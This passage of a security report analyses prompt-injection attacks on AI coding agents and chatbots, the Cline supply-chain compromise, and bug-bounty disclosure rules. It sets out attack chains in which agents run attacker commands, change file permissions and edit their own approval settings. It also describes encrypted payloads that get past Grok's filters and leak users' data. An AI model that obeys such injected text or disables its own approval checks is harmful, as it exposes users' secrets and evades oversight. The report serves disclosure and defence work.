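Both studies cover only conventional software flaws, so applying them to prompt injection takes some guesswork. An injection may be easier to derive from a fix, since the attacker writes sentences instead of manipulating a computer's memory. But the targeted model may refuse, and the attack works only if the project has unsafe settings. Microsoft's work on Claude Code Action is more relevant. An AI model probed the action for an hour without its code and found nothing useful. After the researchers gave the model the code and directed its work, they found the leak together.

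Some criminals already move quickly against conventional flaws. A researcher at the security firm Dream describes an attacker who had a working exploit nine hours after disclosure (Axios, *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook*, 2026). *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign, tracked by the security firm GreyNoise, in which one person's AI agents attacked print-management servers through two flaws disclosed four days earlier and broke into 395 organisations.

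These cases may not be typical. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) examined a decade of public records, including more than 300,000 CVEs, and found that the time from disclosure to attack "has not shifted noticeably so far". Such records are unlikely to include attacks on flaws that never received a CVE.

Attackers have shown signs of interest in GitHub agents. Microsoft began its research after seeing injection attempts in public projects that used agents from several vendors. In one attempt, an agent added hidden code to a documentation page, which would have stolen visitors' login sessions if the project had accepted the change. This happened in a copy of the real project, where Microsoft believes someone was testing payloads before disclosing or exploiting them.

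Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. A vendor of GitHub agents could do that, then publish the fix, a CVE and instructions for owners on the same day, leaving out the payload. Criminals would still learn of the flaw, but no sooner than owners would.

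## Cline: an unanswered report and a compromised release

Anthropic, Google and GitHub all replied to the researchers who reported flaws in their GitHub agents. Cline, which makes an open-source coding assistant with about five million installations, did not answer the security researcher Adnan Khan for 39 days. During that time, someone attacked Cline's real project with an exploit very similar to the one Khan had reported. Later, someone used a stolen key to send an altered release to Cline's users.

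| Date | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds an AI agent that reads new issues | −11 |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately | 0 |
| 28 January | An unknown actor attacks Cline's project | 27 |
| 9 February | Khan publishes, and Cline removes the agent about 30 minutes later | 39 |
| 17 February | Someone publishes an altered release with a stolen key | 47 |

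### From an issue title to the publishing keys

Cline's agent was Anthropic's Claude Code Action, which it used to give a first response to new issues. Cline had turned off the check that limits the action to people with write access, and had let the agent run commands. Aikido had described this misconfiguration as PromptPwnd less than three weeks earlier. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, sets out how a single issue could lead to Cline's publishing keys:

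1. The attacker opens an issue whose title tells Claude to install a helper program before going on with its work. The workflow copies the title into Claude's prompt.
2. Claude runs the installation command. The package contains a script that starts by itself during installation, so Claude has no chance to inspect it. The attacker's code is now running on the runner.
3. That code fills the project's build cache with junk until GitHub deletes the genuine files, then puts altered files in their place.
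4. At about 2 a.m. UTC, Cline's nightly release workflow loads the altered files. The attacker's code now runs on a machine that holds the publishing keys, and sends them out.

Prompt injection accounts for the first step and for Claude's decision to run the command in the second. In Khan's tests on a copy of the project, Claude ran the command every time. The request looked like routine housekeeping, and the package's address seemed to belong to Cline. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that anyone can copy a public GitHub project and change the copy, and GitHub then also makes the changed code available under the original project's address.

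The remaining steps use weaknesses that have nothing to do with AI. The agent's runner held little worth stealing. It had only an Anthropic API key and a GitHub token with limited permissions, because Cline had kept the publishing keys off it. But the agent and the nightly release shared a build cache, which stores downloaded components so that each run doesn't have to fetch them again. Willison (2026) points out that both workflows used the same label for their stored components, so the release could load whatever the agent's workflow had left there.

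GitHub had recently made this kind of cache poisoning easier. Until November 2025 it cleared out an overfull cache once a day, but since then it has deleted old files as soon as a cache exceeds 10 GB. An attacker can therefore replace them within minutes, and Khan's free tool, Cacheract, automates the work. The last weakness was that the keys Cline used for its nightly test versions could also publish regular releases.

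Cline could have broken this chain by preventing the agent from running commands or by building its releases without the shared cache. On 9 February it removed the agent and stopped using the cache in the workflows that publish releases.

### The attack came before the blog post

Khan sent his report through GitHub's private channel on 1 January and emailed Cline's security address the same day. He wrote to one of Cline's developers on 8 January, after another researcher had tried to get the team's attention on Discord, and messaged the chief executive on 18 January. He received only a ticket number in response to his last email, on 7 February, so he published his findings two days later.

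The attack on the Cline project began before Khan published the flaw, so the case is a weaker argument against publishing unfixed flaws than it appears in Snyk's account. Snyk, a partner of Cline, starts with Khan's publication and writes that an unknown actor exploited the flaw "eight days later". A reader would conclude that the attacker had learned the method from Khan's post.

The security researcher Michael Bargury found an injection attempt against Cline in GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, reports that an account called glthub-actions, with a lower-case L in place of the first "i", opened an issue on Cline's project with an injection in the title. The account opened the issue at 03:51 UTC on 28 January, 12 days before Khan published. About five minutes later, it closed the issue and changed the title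 to "user error".

Khan had separately noticed strange failures in Cline's nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February. A clean-up step had failed without output, a typical sign of Cacheract. Snyk lists these failures in its timeline, although they contradict the order of events in its opening.

Bargury thinks the attacker copied the exploit from Khan's tests. Khan had built a copy of Cline's project to test the attack without touching the real one, and he confirmed to Bargury that the copy had been public until recently. Anyone could read the injected issue titles there from 2 January. The attacker's account became active on 26 January. In an issue title, the attacker asked Claude to install a package with the same invented name Khan had used, and Bargury's first post, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise*, calls the two payloads identical.

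Bargury's final post attributes the whole sequence, from the copied exploit to the altered release, to this account with "high confidence", but the evidence is stronger for some parts than for others. Bargury ran the investigation with Raptor, a tool built on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and published the log. In a draft from 18 February, *Claude Code transcript* (2026) rates the claim that the attacker learned from Khan's copy as medium confidence, and the claim that the same account published the altered release as low confidence, for lack of direct evidence. An earlier version raised the suspicion that Khan himself ran the attacking account, which he denied.

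The date of the attack is close to certain, because it comes from a record that the attacker couldn't edit. Copying is the best explanation of the shared package name, though the attacker was already looking for weak GitHub workflows and might have found Cline's without help. Who published the altered release is still unknown.

### The wrong token

On 10 February Cline told Khan that it had replaced the relevant keys. The same day, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have Cline's keys for npm, the registry programmers use to install JavaScript software, and for OpenVSX, a marketplace for code editor extensions. The sender said both still worked. Khan passed this on to Cline.

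Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked every old key. It had also checked all releases from 21 December to 9 February, found that it had made all of them itself, and concluded that users didn't need to do anything. But one of the old keys still worked, because Cline had deleted the wrong npm token. The release check could not reveal this mistake because it could only detect releases already published with a stolen key.

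At 11:26 UTC on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. According to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), which reproduces Cline's advisory, the only change from the previous version was an added script that installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can run commands on its owner's computer.

The security company StepSecurity noticed the release 14 minutes after it appeared. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, explains that Cline's regular releases came from GitHub's automation with a signed record of their origin, but this one came from an ordinary user account and had no such record. The automated method uses a short-lived credential for each release, so there is no lasting token to steal. But Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, infers that Cline had left the older,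 token-based method enabled, contrary to npm's advice.

Cline released a clean version at 19:23 UTC. Seven minutes later, it marked the altered version as deprecated, just over eight hours after that version had appeared. It then revoked the right token. Users who had installed the altered version had to remove OpenClaw themselves, because updating Cline did not remove it. Cline's extension for code editors was unaffected.

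### How many people installed it

Likhith puts the number of downloads at about 4,000, which is plausible given the package's normal traffic. The security company Socket, quoted in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026), gives about 90,000 downloads a week, and Plate counted 418,545 in the 30 days up to 17 February. At those rates, eight hours would produce between 4,300 and 4,650 downloads.

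The number of affected people is probably lower than the number of downloads, because automated build systems also download packages, often repeatedly. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeated a blog's headline that treated the downloads as separate computers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

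Cline rated the incident low severity. Plate agrees and finds it closer to a prank than a serious attack, because the script installed OpenClaw without starting the background service through which it takes commands. Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous to install without asking, since that service can reach passwords and keeps running after a restart. Plate's view fits this release better, because the service didn't start unless the user set it up. Bargury disputes the low rating and calls the severity "as high as it gets". The rating is fair for what the altered release did, but it doesn't account for the damage the stolen token made possible.

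### Bounty hunter or criminal

Bargury is highly confident that glthub-actions was a bug bounty hunter. On 27 January the account had tried to attack a New Relic test project, which Bargury says the software company had set up for bounty hunters. It hid a command in the name of a branch, a parallel version of the code, to try to get a workflow to run it. This was ordinary command injection and involved no AI.

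The altered release also suggests that its publisher was not after money, since a thief could have used the same token to install software that steals passwords. The anonymous email is also hard to explain if the sender was a thief, who would gain nothing by warning that a stolen key still worked. If the sender also published the release, the harmless package may have been meant to prove that the keys still worked after Cline had insisted they didn't. This is speculation, because nobody has shown that the attacker, the sender and the publisher were the same person.

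The New Relic evidence is weaker than Bargury suggests. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* (2026) describes another account that tried the same kind of attack on New Relic's project on the same day. A month later that account attacked Trivy, a widely used security scanner. One of Trivy's maintainers thinks the account's owner was also behind hackerbot-claw, an automated campaign that began about five hours later and targeted several well-known projects. BoostSecurity does not connect the account with Cline, but the account's history shows that people with worse intentions were also practising on New Relic's project. BoostSecurity also guesses that the project was a training exercise, which would have attracted both kinds of people.

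The attacker doesn't look like a careful researcher either. The account imitated GitHub's name, disguised the issue it opened and targeted a live project without permission. Whoever published the release could have proved that the token worked without putting software on other people's computers. A reckless bounty hunter seems somewhat more likely than a criminal, but the evidence is inconclusive.

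In either case, the damage stayed small because of what the publisher chose to install. From about the start of February until Cline replaced its keys on 9 February, the attacker may also have been able to publish the editor extension, which many programmers have set to update automatically.

### Three ways to prevent the release

If Cline had removed the agent by 27 January, 26 days after the report, the attack on the following day would have failed. That was ample time. Google had repaired its similar workflow within four days of Aikido's report, and Cline fixed its own about half an hour after the flaw became public.

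Khan is scathing about the delay, noting that Cline advertises its compliance with SOC 2, a standard for security audits, and so might be expected to read its security inbox. In its messages to Khan, Cline called its response time "unacceptable" and promised to handle such reports promptly in future. It also said that requiring a maintainer's approval for production releases had reduced the risk. That defence is weak, because on 17 February the stolen token was enough to publish a release without anyone's approval.

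Khan had found the flaw within about ten days of its introduction, roughly four weeks before the attack. Coordinated disclosure gave Cline that time to fix it, but this did not help users while nobody read the report. The 90 days that researchers often allow a vendor would have been far too long here. Khan might have protected users better by publishing in mid-January, although he could not have known that an attack was coming.

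Khan was right to test on a copy of Cline's project, and he has stressed that he did no overt testing on the project itself. But if the copy had been private, the attacker would probably not have had a ready-made payload on 28 January. Khan would also have had to hide his test package, which he had put in a public copy of Cline's code under another account. The log of Bargury's investigation includes a recommendation to use private copies for all such tests, even while a report is still confidential.

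This might only have delayed the attack. Cline's workflow file was public, Aikido had explained what was wrong with such files, and Cacheract was free to download. The attacker had already shown an interest in GitHub workflows and might have combined these without Khan's example. Even so, this part of the case counts most against security research as a protection. Khan reported the flaw confidentially, but his experiments were open to anyone who looked, and they probably gave the attacker a tested exploit while the people who could have fixed the flaw were ignoring his emails.

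If Cline had deleted the correct token on 9 February, the altered release would not have happened, even though the January attack had apparently succeeded. Khan's message of 10 February, a week before the release, gave Cline another chance to catch the mistake, either by checking which tokens were still active or by trying to use the old one. Cline later admitted to Khan that he had been right and that it should have investigated more carefully "rather than treating our rotation as complete".

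The flaw in the agent was open for 50 days, and the stolen token remained usable for another eight. Cline's users were therefore at risk for longer than the 39 days between the report and the fix.

Khan's decision to publish is easier to defend than the common account suggests. His readers had about half an hour to use the method before Cline removed the agent, and nobody is known to have done so. The post got Cline to act after five and a half weeks of silence, and the warning about the keys reached Khan the next day. If Cline had checked its tokens then, the incident would have ended a week before any user installed the altered release.

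## Coding assistants and Grok: flaws published before they were fixed

Adnan Khan published Cline's flaw because nobody at the company answered him. Six months earlier, Johann Rehberger had faced the same decision with several vendors. In August 2025 he ran a series on his blog, Embrace the Red, about flaws in AI products, mostly coding assistants. According to the blog's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), he wanted to publicize the risks and get unresponsive vendors to act. Vendors had already fixed some of the flaws, but others could still be exploited when he published them.

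### The Month of AI Bugs

Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts. Of these, 27 each deal with one product, and together they cover 15 products.

| Status on the day of publication | Posts | Products (number of posts if more than one) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed earlier or that day | 10 | Amazon Q Developer (3), Amp (3), Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Kiro |
| Unfixed, but fixed by December 2025 | 1 | ChatGPT |
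| No known fix more than 120 days after the report | 5 | Devin (3), OpenHands (2) |
| No known fix less than 90 days after the report | 2 | ChatGPT Codex, Google Jules |
| Status not established | 9 | Windsurf (4), Google Jules (2), Anthropic's file server, Cline, Manus |
| Not about a single product | 2 | Research agents in general; a demonstration virus |

Most of these classifications come from Rehberger's disclosure notes. Two of the Amp posts count as fixed because their titles include the word "fixed". The dates for two of the Amazon Q posts come from *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a security bulletin from Amazon's cloud company, AWS. The source for the later ChatGPT fix is Rehberger's talk *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2025). Between eight and 17 posts therefore described a flaw that still worked. Counting posts exaggerates some vendors' share, since all three Devin posts come from a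 single report.

Most of the vendors that fixed their flaws did so quickly. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes a leak in that assistant, which Anthropic fixed in 11 days. Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands, but it ran a few supposedly harmless ones, such as ping, without asking. Ping makes a DNS lookup, so an injected instruction could use it to leak a secret key. Check Point later leaked data from ChatGPT in a similar way. Rehberger found the weak commands by asking Claude Code to search its own list.

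Amazon Q had the same leak and a more serious flaw. It treated the file-search command "find" as harmless, although "find" can also start other programs. AWS fixed this in 13 days, then asked Rehberger to delay his post for a month so that it could assign a CVE. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* reports that AWS then refused the CVE, saying the attack "first requires system compromise". AWS issued its bulletin seven weeks after he published the post.

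Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, acknowledged Rehberger's report of 6 April within days but never answered his questions about a fix. In Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, a GitHub issue leads Devin to a website with a malicious program. When Devin couldn't run the program for lack of permission, it changed the file's permissions and tried again, which gave Rehberger remote control of the machine. OpenHands, an open-source agent, could leak a GitHub token through an image URL, as ChatGPT had leaked data in 2023. Embrace The Red's *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta* shows that the maintainers had known of the flaw for more than four months.

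OpenAI rejected the report on its coding agent Codex as "not applicable" the day it arrived. By default, Codex has no internet access while it works, but users can choose a preset that allows access to 71 domains from which programmers download components. Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* points out that one of them is azure.com, where anyone can rent a server from Microsoft. ChatGPT's url_safe check had the same kind of gap.

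Google's agent Jules followed instructions written in Unicode tag characters, which don't appear on screen but can be read by a model. A programmer could therefore give Jules an issue that looked harmless but contained hidden instructions. Rehberger had reported this behaviour in Google's models in February 2024, almost 18 months before Embrace The Red published *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*.

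### Assistants that edit their own settings

Asking the user before each command is a rule outside the model, so it should hold even when an injection succeeds. But the assistant's settings file controls whether it has to ask, and several assistants could edit that file. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* shows how this worked in Microsoft's code editor, VS Code:

1. The attacker puts a payload in a comment in a source file, or in a web page or GitHub issue.
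2. A programmer asks Copilot to explain the file.
3. Copilot follows the payload and adds a line to the project's settings that approves all later actions. It doesn't need approval for this, because it may write files in the project freely.
4. The new setting takes effect at once, and Copilot runs the attacker's command without asking.

A second version uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools. The assistant's settings list each tool server with the command that starts it. An attacker can get the assistant to add a false entry with a command of the attacker's choice. Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, and Kiro, an AI code editor from AWS, ran the command in a new entry as soon as the assistant saved it.

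Sourcegraph blocked this attack route in Amp within a few days. Roo Code, another assistant, blocked it in version 3.22.6, according to Vulners' *CVE-2025-53536 Roo Code allows Potential Remote Code Execution via .vscode/settings.json*. The Roo Code flaw affected only users who had let the assistant write files without asking.

AWS took 17 days to fix Kiro by making it ask before it changes these files. According to the bulletin, this fix applies in Supervised mode, so users of Autopilot mode did not get the same protection. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* recommends keeping security settings in the user's profile, outside the project, but that helps only if the assistant can't write there. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* shows that Amp already kept its settings in the profile and could still edit them.

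Microsoft released its fix for Copilot on 12 August 2025, 44 days after Rehberger's report. Microsoft told him it had already been tracking the problem, and he credits two other researchers, Markus Vervier and Ari Marzouk, with finding it too. This is good evidence of rediscovery, though all three were specialists looking at the same new kind of product. Marzouk then got around the fix. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* reproduces his post of 27 November announcing that Microsoft had released a second fix.

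Protecting one file still leaves others exposed. Rehberger told Microsoft that Copilot could also edit the file that defines a project's automatic tasks. If a programmer uses several assistants on one project, one assistant could rewrite another's settings.

Researchers kept finding this route in 2026. PT Security's *PT-2026-33069 · Codeium · Windsurf* (2026) describes a web page that could make the code editor Windsurf add a malicious MCP entry without user action. In July, the security company Intezer (2026) reached the same result in Kiro through Kiro's MCP settings, despite its approval step. Cymulate, which tests companies' security, lists changes to configuration files as one of two classes of flaw it found across five coding tools.

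### IDEsaster

Marzouk's bypass was part of IDEsaster, a six-month study of AI code editors, or integrated development environments (IDEs), that he published in December 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reports more than 30 flaws, 24 of which had CVEs. Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* lists ten affected products, including Copilot, Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and reports that every product Marzouk tested was vulnerable.

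In each attack, an injected instruction led the assistant to use a tool that needed no approval, and an ordinary editor feature then caused the damage. Editors had loaded settings and started tasks from project files for years. This was reasonably safe while only programmers changed those files, but an assistant can now change them on a stranger's instructions.

Many AI products build on the same few editors, so an attacker can reuse one attack chain in several of them. The shared design also gives vendors a specific weakness to fix. A vendor could require approval for any change to a file from which the editor starts programs, which would stop the settings attack however it was worded. But finding all such files is difficult. Cursor had a similar problem with images. It stopped one leak through its diagrams in July 2025, but SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-61589* describes another through the same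 feature, which needed a further fix in version 1.7.

### Encrypted instructions in Grok

In June 2026 the security company Adversa AI reported a leak in Grok, the chatbot made by xAI. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026), published on 20 August, explains that encryption hid the payload from filters:

1. The user asks Grok to summarise a web page. The page contains an encrypted passage, the material for the key and directions for decrypting it.
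2. A filter checks the page but finds no instruction that it recognises. It would have to decrypt the passage to read it, and such filters only classify text.
3. Grok runs a decryption program in its sandbox.
4. The attacker's instructions come back as the output of Grok's own program, which the model trusts more than a web page.
5. Grok follows them and sends the user's chat data to the attacker.

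Attackers had long disguised payloads with simple encodings such as Base64, which a model can read directly. To read a strongly encrypted payload, the model has to decrypt it in the sandbox, which makes the attacker's text look like a trusted result.

Adversa recommends recording where text came from and checking any action whose content comes from a web page or a decrypted passage. CaMeL's labels work in much the same way. Filtering the sandbox's output might also help, because the instructions are in plain text by then, but an attacker could reword them to get past the filter.

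Adversa could still reproduce the leak on 19 August, and it is unclear whether xAI has fixed it since. The same technique made Google's Gemini produce content it normally refuses. The success rate against Gemini had fallen sharply since June, although Google had not stopped the attack completely. Adversa sells AI security, so it gains from the publicity. It published after 51 to 80 days, less than the 90 days researchers often allow, but withheld the working payload.

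### Should researchers report every injection privately?

Michael Bargury, who investigated the attack on Cline, thinks private reporting is the wrong model for most prompt injections. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, a post on his blog mbgsec, he argues that a vendor who blocks one prompt does little for users, because someone will find another, often on the same day. He says calling the flaw "fixed" misleads the people who decide how much access to give an agent. In his view, successful injections demonstrate a risk that the vendor accepted in return for a more powerful product, and researchers should share them openly, as they share new malware, instead of sending them to the vendor first.

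He makes an exception for vendors who take a risk without realising it. In that case, a report should describe the agent's architecture rather than a particular prompt. The settings flaw fits this exception well, since vendors could make an assistant ask before editing a few files without losing much.

For a few weeks in the summer of 2025, Copilot, Amazon Q and Kiro all had flaws that let an injection run commands. Rehberger used such flaws to build AgentHopper, a demonstration virus with separate instructions for each assistant. It infected a programmer's other projects and uploaded them to GitHub, where it could reach the next programmer who asked an assistant about the code. Embrace The Red published its post on the virus, *AgentHopper*, only after the vendors had patched every flaw the virus used. If Rehberger had published each flaw when he found it, a criminal could have tried the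 same attack before the vendors patched them.

Bargury's case is stronger for Devin, which can run commands and has unrestricted internet access by default. Willison (2025) observes in *The Summer of Johann* that vendors mostly left flaws open where a fix would have made the product much less useful. Four months of confidentiality kept Devin's users from learning of the risk and brought no known fix. Even so, Cognition could have stopped Devin from loading external images with little downside.

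The comparison with malware is imperfect because a company can scan its own computers for a known malicious file, but a Grok user can't install a filter on xAI's machines. An attacker can also reword a payload more easily than most malware authors can rewrite a program. A shared example is therefore more useful as a warning than as a pattern to block.

### Whether publication brought fixes or attacks

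Supporters of coordinated disclosure argue that a deadline makes vendors act, and that publication lets users protect themselves if vendors don't. The cases here give the first claim mixed support. Cline removed its agent half an hour after Khan's post. OpenAI had closed ChatGPT's storage route by the end of December 2025, but Rehberger and Zenity had both published that route in August, so Rehberger's post may not have been the reason. OpenHands replied to Rehberger on the day he published, but he had also emailed again the day before.

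In other cases, publication changed little. PromptArmor warns in a guide to Codex that attackers can still get data out through domains on the ready-made list. Windsurf did not answer HiddenLayer (2025) either. The team reported a leak of secret keys on 1 August, followed up without success and published on 17 October.

The clearest failure was Google's. In 2025 it paid about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's code, and that November it released Antigravity, an editor based on that code. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* reports that Antigravity had data leaks Rehberger had reported to Windsurf in May and published in August. It also followed invisible instructions, as Jules had. Google listed the problems publicly once researchers began reporting them again. Wiz's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2026), which announces a talk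 by Rehberger, says he sees the return of such flaws as a sign that vendors are getting used to them.

The second claim has better support. AWS had told customers nothing about its prompt injection fixes before the series, and it cited Rehberger's posts as the reason for issuing its bulletin. Users of Devin and OpenHands who read security blogs learned that they should keep valuable secrets away from these agents, but users who never read such blogs probably learned nothing.

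There is little evidence about whether attackers exploited these flaws. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's record for the Copilot flaw, which lists it as "Not Exploited". But Microsoft assigned that status when it released the fix, on the same day that Rehberger published, so it can't show whether criminals used his post afterwards. Rehberger mentions no victims in his notes on the unfixed flaws, but he also wrote those on the day of publication. PT Security's vulnerability database entry on the 2026 Windsurf flaw refers to "real-world incidents". This may mean that criminals have used the settings route, but the entry is weak evidence without a named victim.

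Researchers can also limit the risk by choosing how much to publish. Rehberger published the full payload for Codex while the attack still worked. For Antigravity, he described the flaws and the precautions users could take but left out the payloads, as Adversa later did with Grok. Leaving them out gave less capable attackers nothing to copy, though skilled ones could still have worked out the details.

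## What bug bounty programmes accept, pay for and reject

A researcher with a working prompt injection can publish it, as Rehberger did with flaws that vendors had left open, or report it privately and perhaps earn a bounty. A bounty programme's rules influence that choice. They also influence what researchers look for, since few people will spend weeks on a kind of flaw that no vendor pays for.

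### The Edinburgh study

The broadest survey of these rules is a University of Edinburgh study by Piao and colleagues. They chose 264 vendors from product lists published by Gartner, a market research company, and left out firms that only add a chatbot to their website. They searched for each vendor's policy in a directory of security contacts, on the main bounty platforms and on the web, and found 168 documents. Two researchers separately classified a sample of 100 passages about AI and largely agreed. The team also used archived copies to track policy changes up to August 2025.

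About 40 per cent of the vendors paid for reports and 16 per cent accepted them without paying. Another 8 per cent gave only a contact address, and 36 per cent had no public channel. Only 48 vendors, or 18 per cent, mentioned AI risks, but a vendor that did not mention AI flaws might still fix them. Cursor's policy did not mention them, for example, but the company had fixed an injection flaw that let an attacker run code.

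Of the 14 policy mentions of prompt injection in the study, ten put it in scope and four ruled it out. Vendors were more willing to accept a flaw when their policy described it by its consequences. All nine mentions of unauthorised access to data put it in scope, compared with three of 11 mentions of jailbreaks. A prompt injection that leaks a customer's email is also unauthorised access to data, so a researcher may do better to describe it that way.

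Eight vendors excluded AI flaws with no demonstrable impact, and seven excluded behaviour they considered normal for a model. OpenAI argued that flaws in models "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* make a similar distinction for misuse in general. A security vulnerability needs a fix, but an abuse risk often comes with a useful feature, so Google would rather limit misuse on a large scale than switch the feature off.

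The study found 33 programmes that published their rewards for AI flaws. Twenty used the same scale as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. No vendor offered more for an AI flaw than for the most severe conventional ones. Low rewards are therefore a smaller obstacle for someone who reports a prompt injection than the rules on which reports qualify.

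Fourteen mentions are a small sample, and the study's history of the policies seems less reliable than its counts. It lists Asana, a project management software company, as accepting reports of prompt injection in 2020, two years before the attack had that name. The data also end before Google and OpenAI started their current programmes for AI flaws.

### What the largest vendors require

OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026, alongside its older programme for security flaws. It covers "third party prompt injection", in which an attacker's text makes another person's agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The attack has to work at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for them.

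Google announced its AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025, in Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), *How we’re securing the AI frontier*. The program seems to pay for what a prompt injection does to a victim and not for the injection itself, which would explain why press accounts of its rules appear to conflict. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections are out of scope, but OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two injections as examples of what qualifies. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. The wording of the top category, quoted in TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, supports this reading because it covers attacks that change a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact".

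Microsoft has separate rules for its two main Copilot products. The *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer version and excludes injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product that EchoLeak and ReLeak attacked, Microsoft ran a month-long programme in early 2026, open only to participants in its Zero Day Quest hacking event. That programme had ended by the time Cato reported ReLeak that summer. Microsoft can still pay for such reports under a general award policy, but researchers can be less sure in advance that it will.

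| Programme | Harm required | Reliability required | Maximum payment | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Harmful action by another user's agent, or a leak of that user's sensitive data | At least 50% of attempts | Not given in the announcement | Jailbreaks; breaches of content rules without demonstrable harm |
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Clear security impact, for the top category | Not given in press accounts | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Injections and jailbreaks in themselves; issues Google already knows about |
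| Microsoft Copilot (private users) | Security impact on another user, of at least moderate severity | Must work on the latest version | $30,000, or more at Microsoft's discretion | Leaks of the system prompt; known flaws; categories for which Microsoft is investigating "broad mitigations" |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (17 February to 18 March 2026) | Security impact on another user, of important or critical severity | Must work on the latest version | $30,000, or more at Microsoft's discretion | As above; also insecure agents that users build themselves |

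Anthropic is harder to classify. Piao and colleagues count it among nine vendors that actively support AI reports, and quote its policy, which seeks "any reports on model safety concerns". It has also extended its bounty to the safeguards around its models, because it believes they will improve as people attack them. But it paid Guan only $100 for reporting the flaw in its GitHub agent.

### The same injection with and without an exit channel

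Suppose a researcher finds that hidden text in an email can make Maria's assistant look up her office door code. In the first version of the attack, the assistant only adds the code to its answer. Only Maria sees it, and she is allowed to. In the second version, the answer also contains a picture whose address carries the code to the attacker's server.

If Maria's assistant is ChatGPT, the first version does not qualify for OpenAI's bounty, because the agent leaked nothing and did no harm. The second version qualifies if it works in at least half of attempts.

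Microsoft would also pay nothing for the first version if the assistant were Copilot Personal. Its award table includes "inference manipulation", which it defines as manipulating a model's response to individual requests without changing the model. Microsoft pays up to $8,000 for this, but only if the manipulation affects another user's security.

The second version is information disclosure. For a high-quality report, Microsoft's table lists awards of $2,000 for a moderate flaw, $6,000 for an important one and $12,000 for a critical one. If the picture request also passes through a Microsoft server that can be made to forward it, the researcher could instead claim server-side request forgery, which pays $3,000, $10,000 or $20,000 at the same three severity levels. Microsoft pays only the highest award a report qualifies for, so the injection would not increase the award for server-side request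 forgery.

In both versions, the model makes the same mistake of obeying a stranger's email. A researcher earns nothing for demonstrating that mistake but possibly thousands of dollars for finding a way to get the data out, so an ambitious researcher will spend the time looking for such channels. This helps Maria somewhat, because the first version did her no harm, and the vendor learns from a report of the second exactly which channel to close. But the assistant still obeys strangers' emails after the vendor closes that channel, and the next researcher to find a way to get data out can claim another bounty.

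A researcher who points out that all these reports share one cause is unlikely to be paid for it. OpenAI may reward flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to harm and come with "actionable, discrete remediation steps". No such steps are known for the shared cause, which is a model's failure to separate instructions from data. The vendors' position is understandable, since they already know about this weakness and another report would not help them. A $30,000 bounty is also small for solving a problem that the vendors' own researchers have not solved.

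### The 50 per cent rule

OpenAI's reliability requirement spares its staff from investigating attacks that worked once by luck, but it also excludes attacks that work less than half the time and are still useful to criminals. If an injection succeeds in one attempt in ten, an attacker who emailed it to 1,000 users whose assistants read it could expect about 100 victims.

The threshold also becomes harder to reach as models improve. In OpenAI's tests, Radware's ShadowLeak email succeeded exactly 50 per cent of the time, so the attack would only just have qualified. Better-defended agents may fail much less often and still leave many people exposed. OpenAI's rule would exclude reports of their remaining weaknesses unless the researcher could first make the attack more reliable.

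Checking the success rate also takes time. If a payload works half the time and a reviewer tries it ten times, it has about a 38 per cent chance of succeeding fewer than five times, and the reviewer would then reject a valid report. More attempts reduce this error, but a single run of Deep Research can take half an hour.

### Antigravity's known issues

Bounty programmes normally refuse to pay for a flaw the vendor already knows about. Google (2023) included this rule in its first criteria for AI reports. The rule makes sense for a conventional flaw, because the vendor needs only one report and will usually fix the flaw soon. But with prompt injection, the "known issue" can be a whole category of attacks that remains unfixed for a long time.

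Antigravity, Google's code editor, inherited data leaks from Windsurf. Willison (2025) notes that Google's page for bug hunters listed as known issues both data theft and code execution through prompt injections that reach the editor's browser agent. Reports of these issues earned no reward, and Google said it was working on fixes. Embrace The Red mentions a second researcher who reported the image-based leak and got a similar response.

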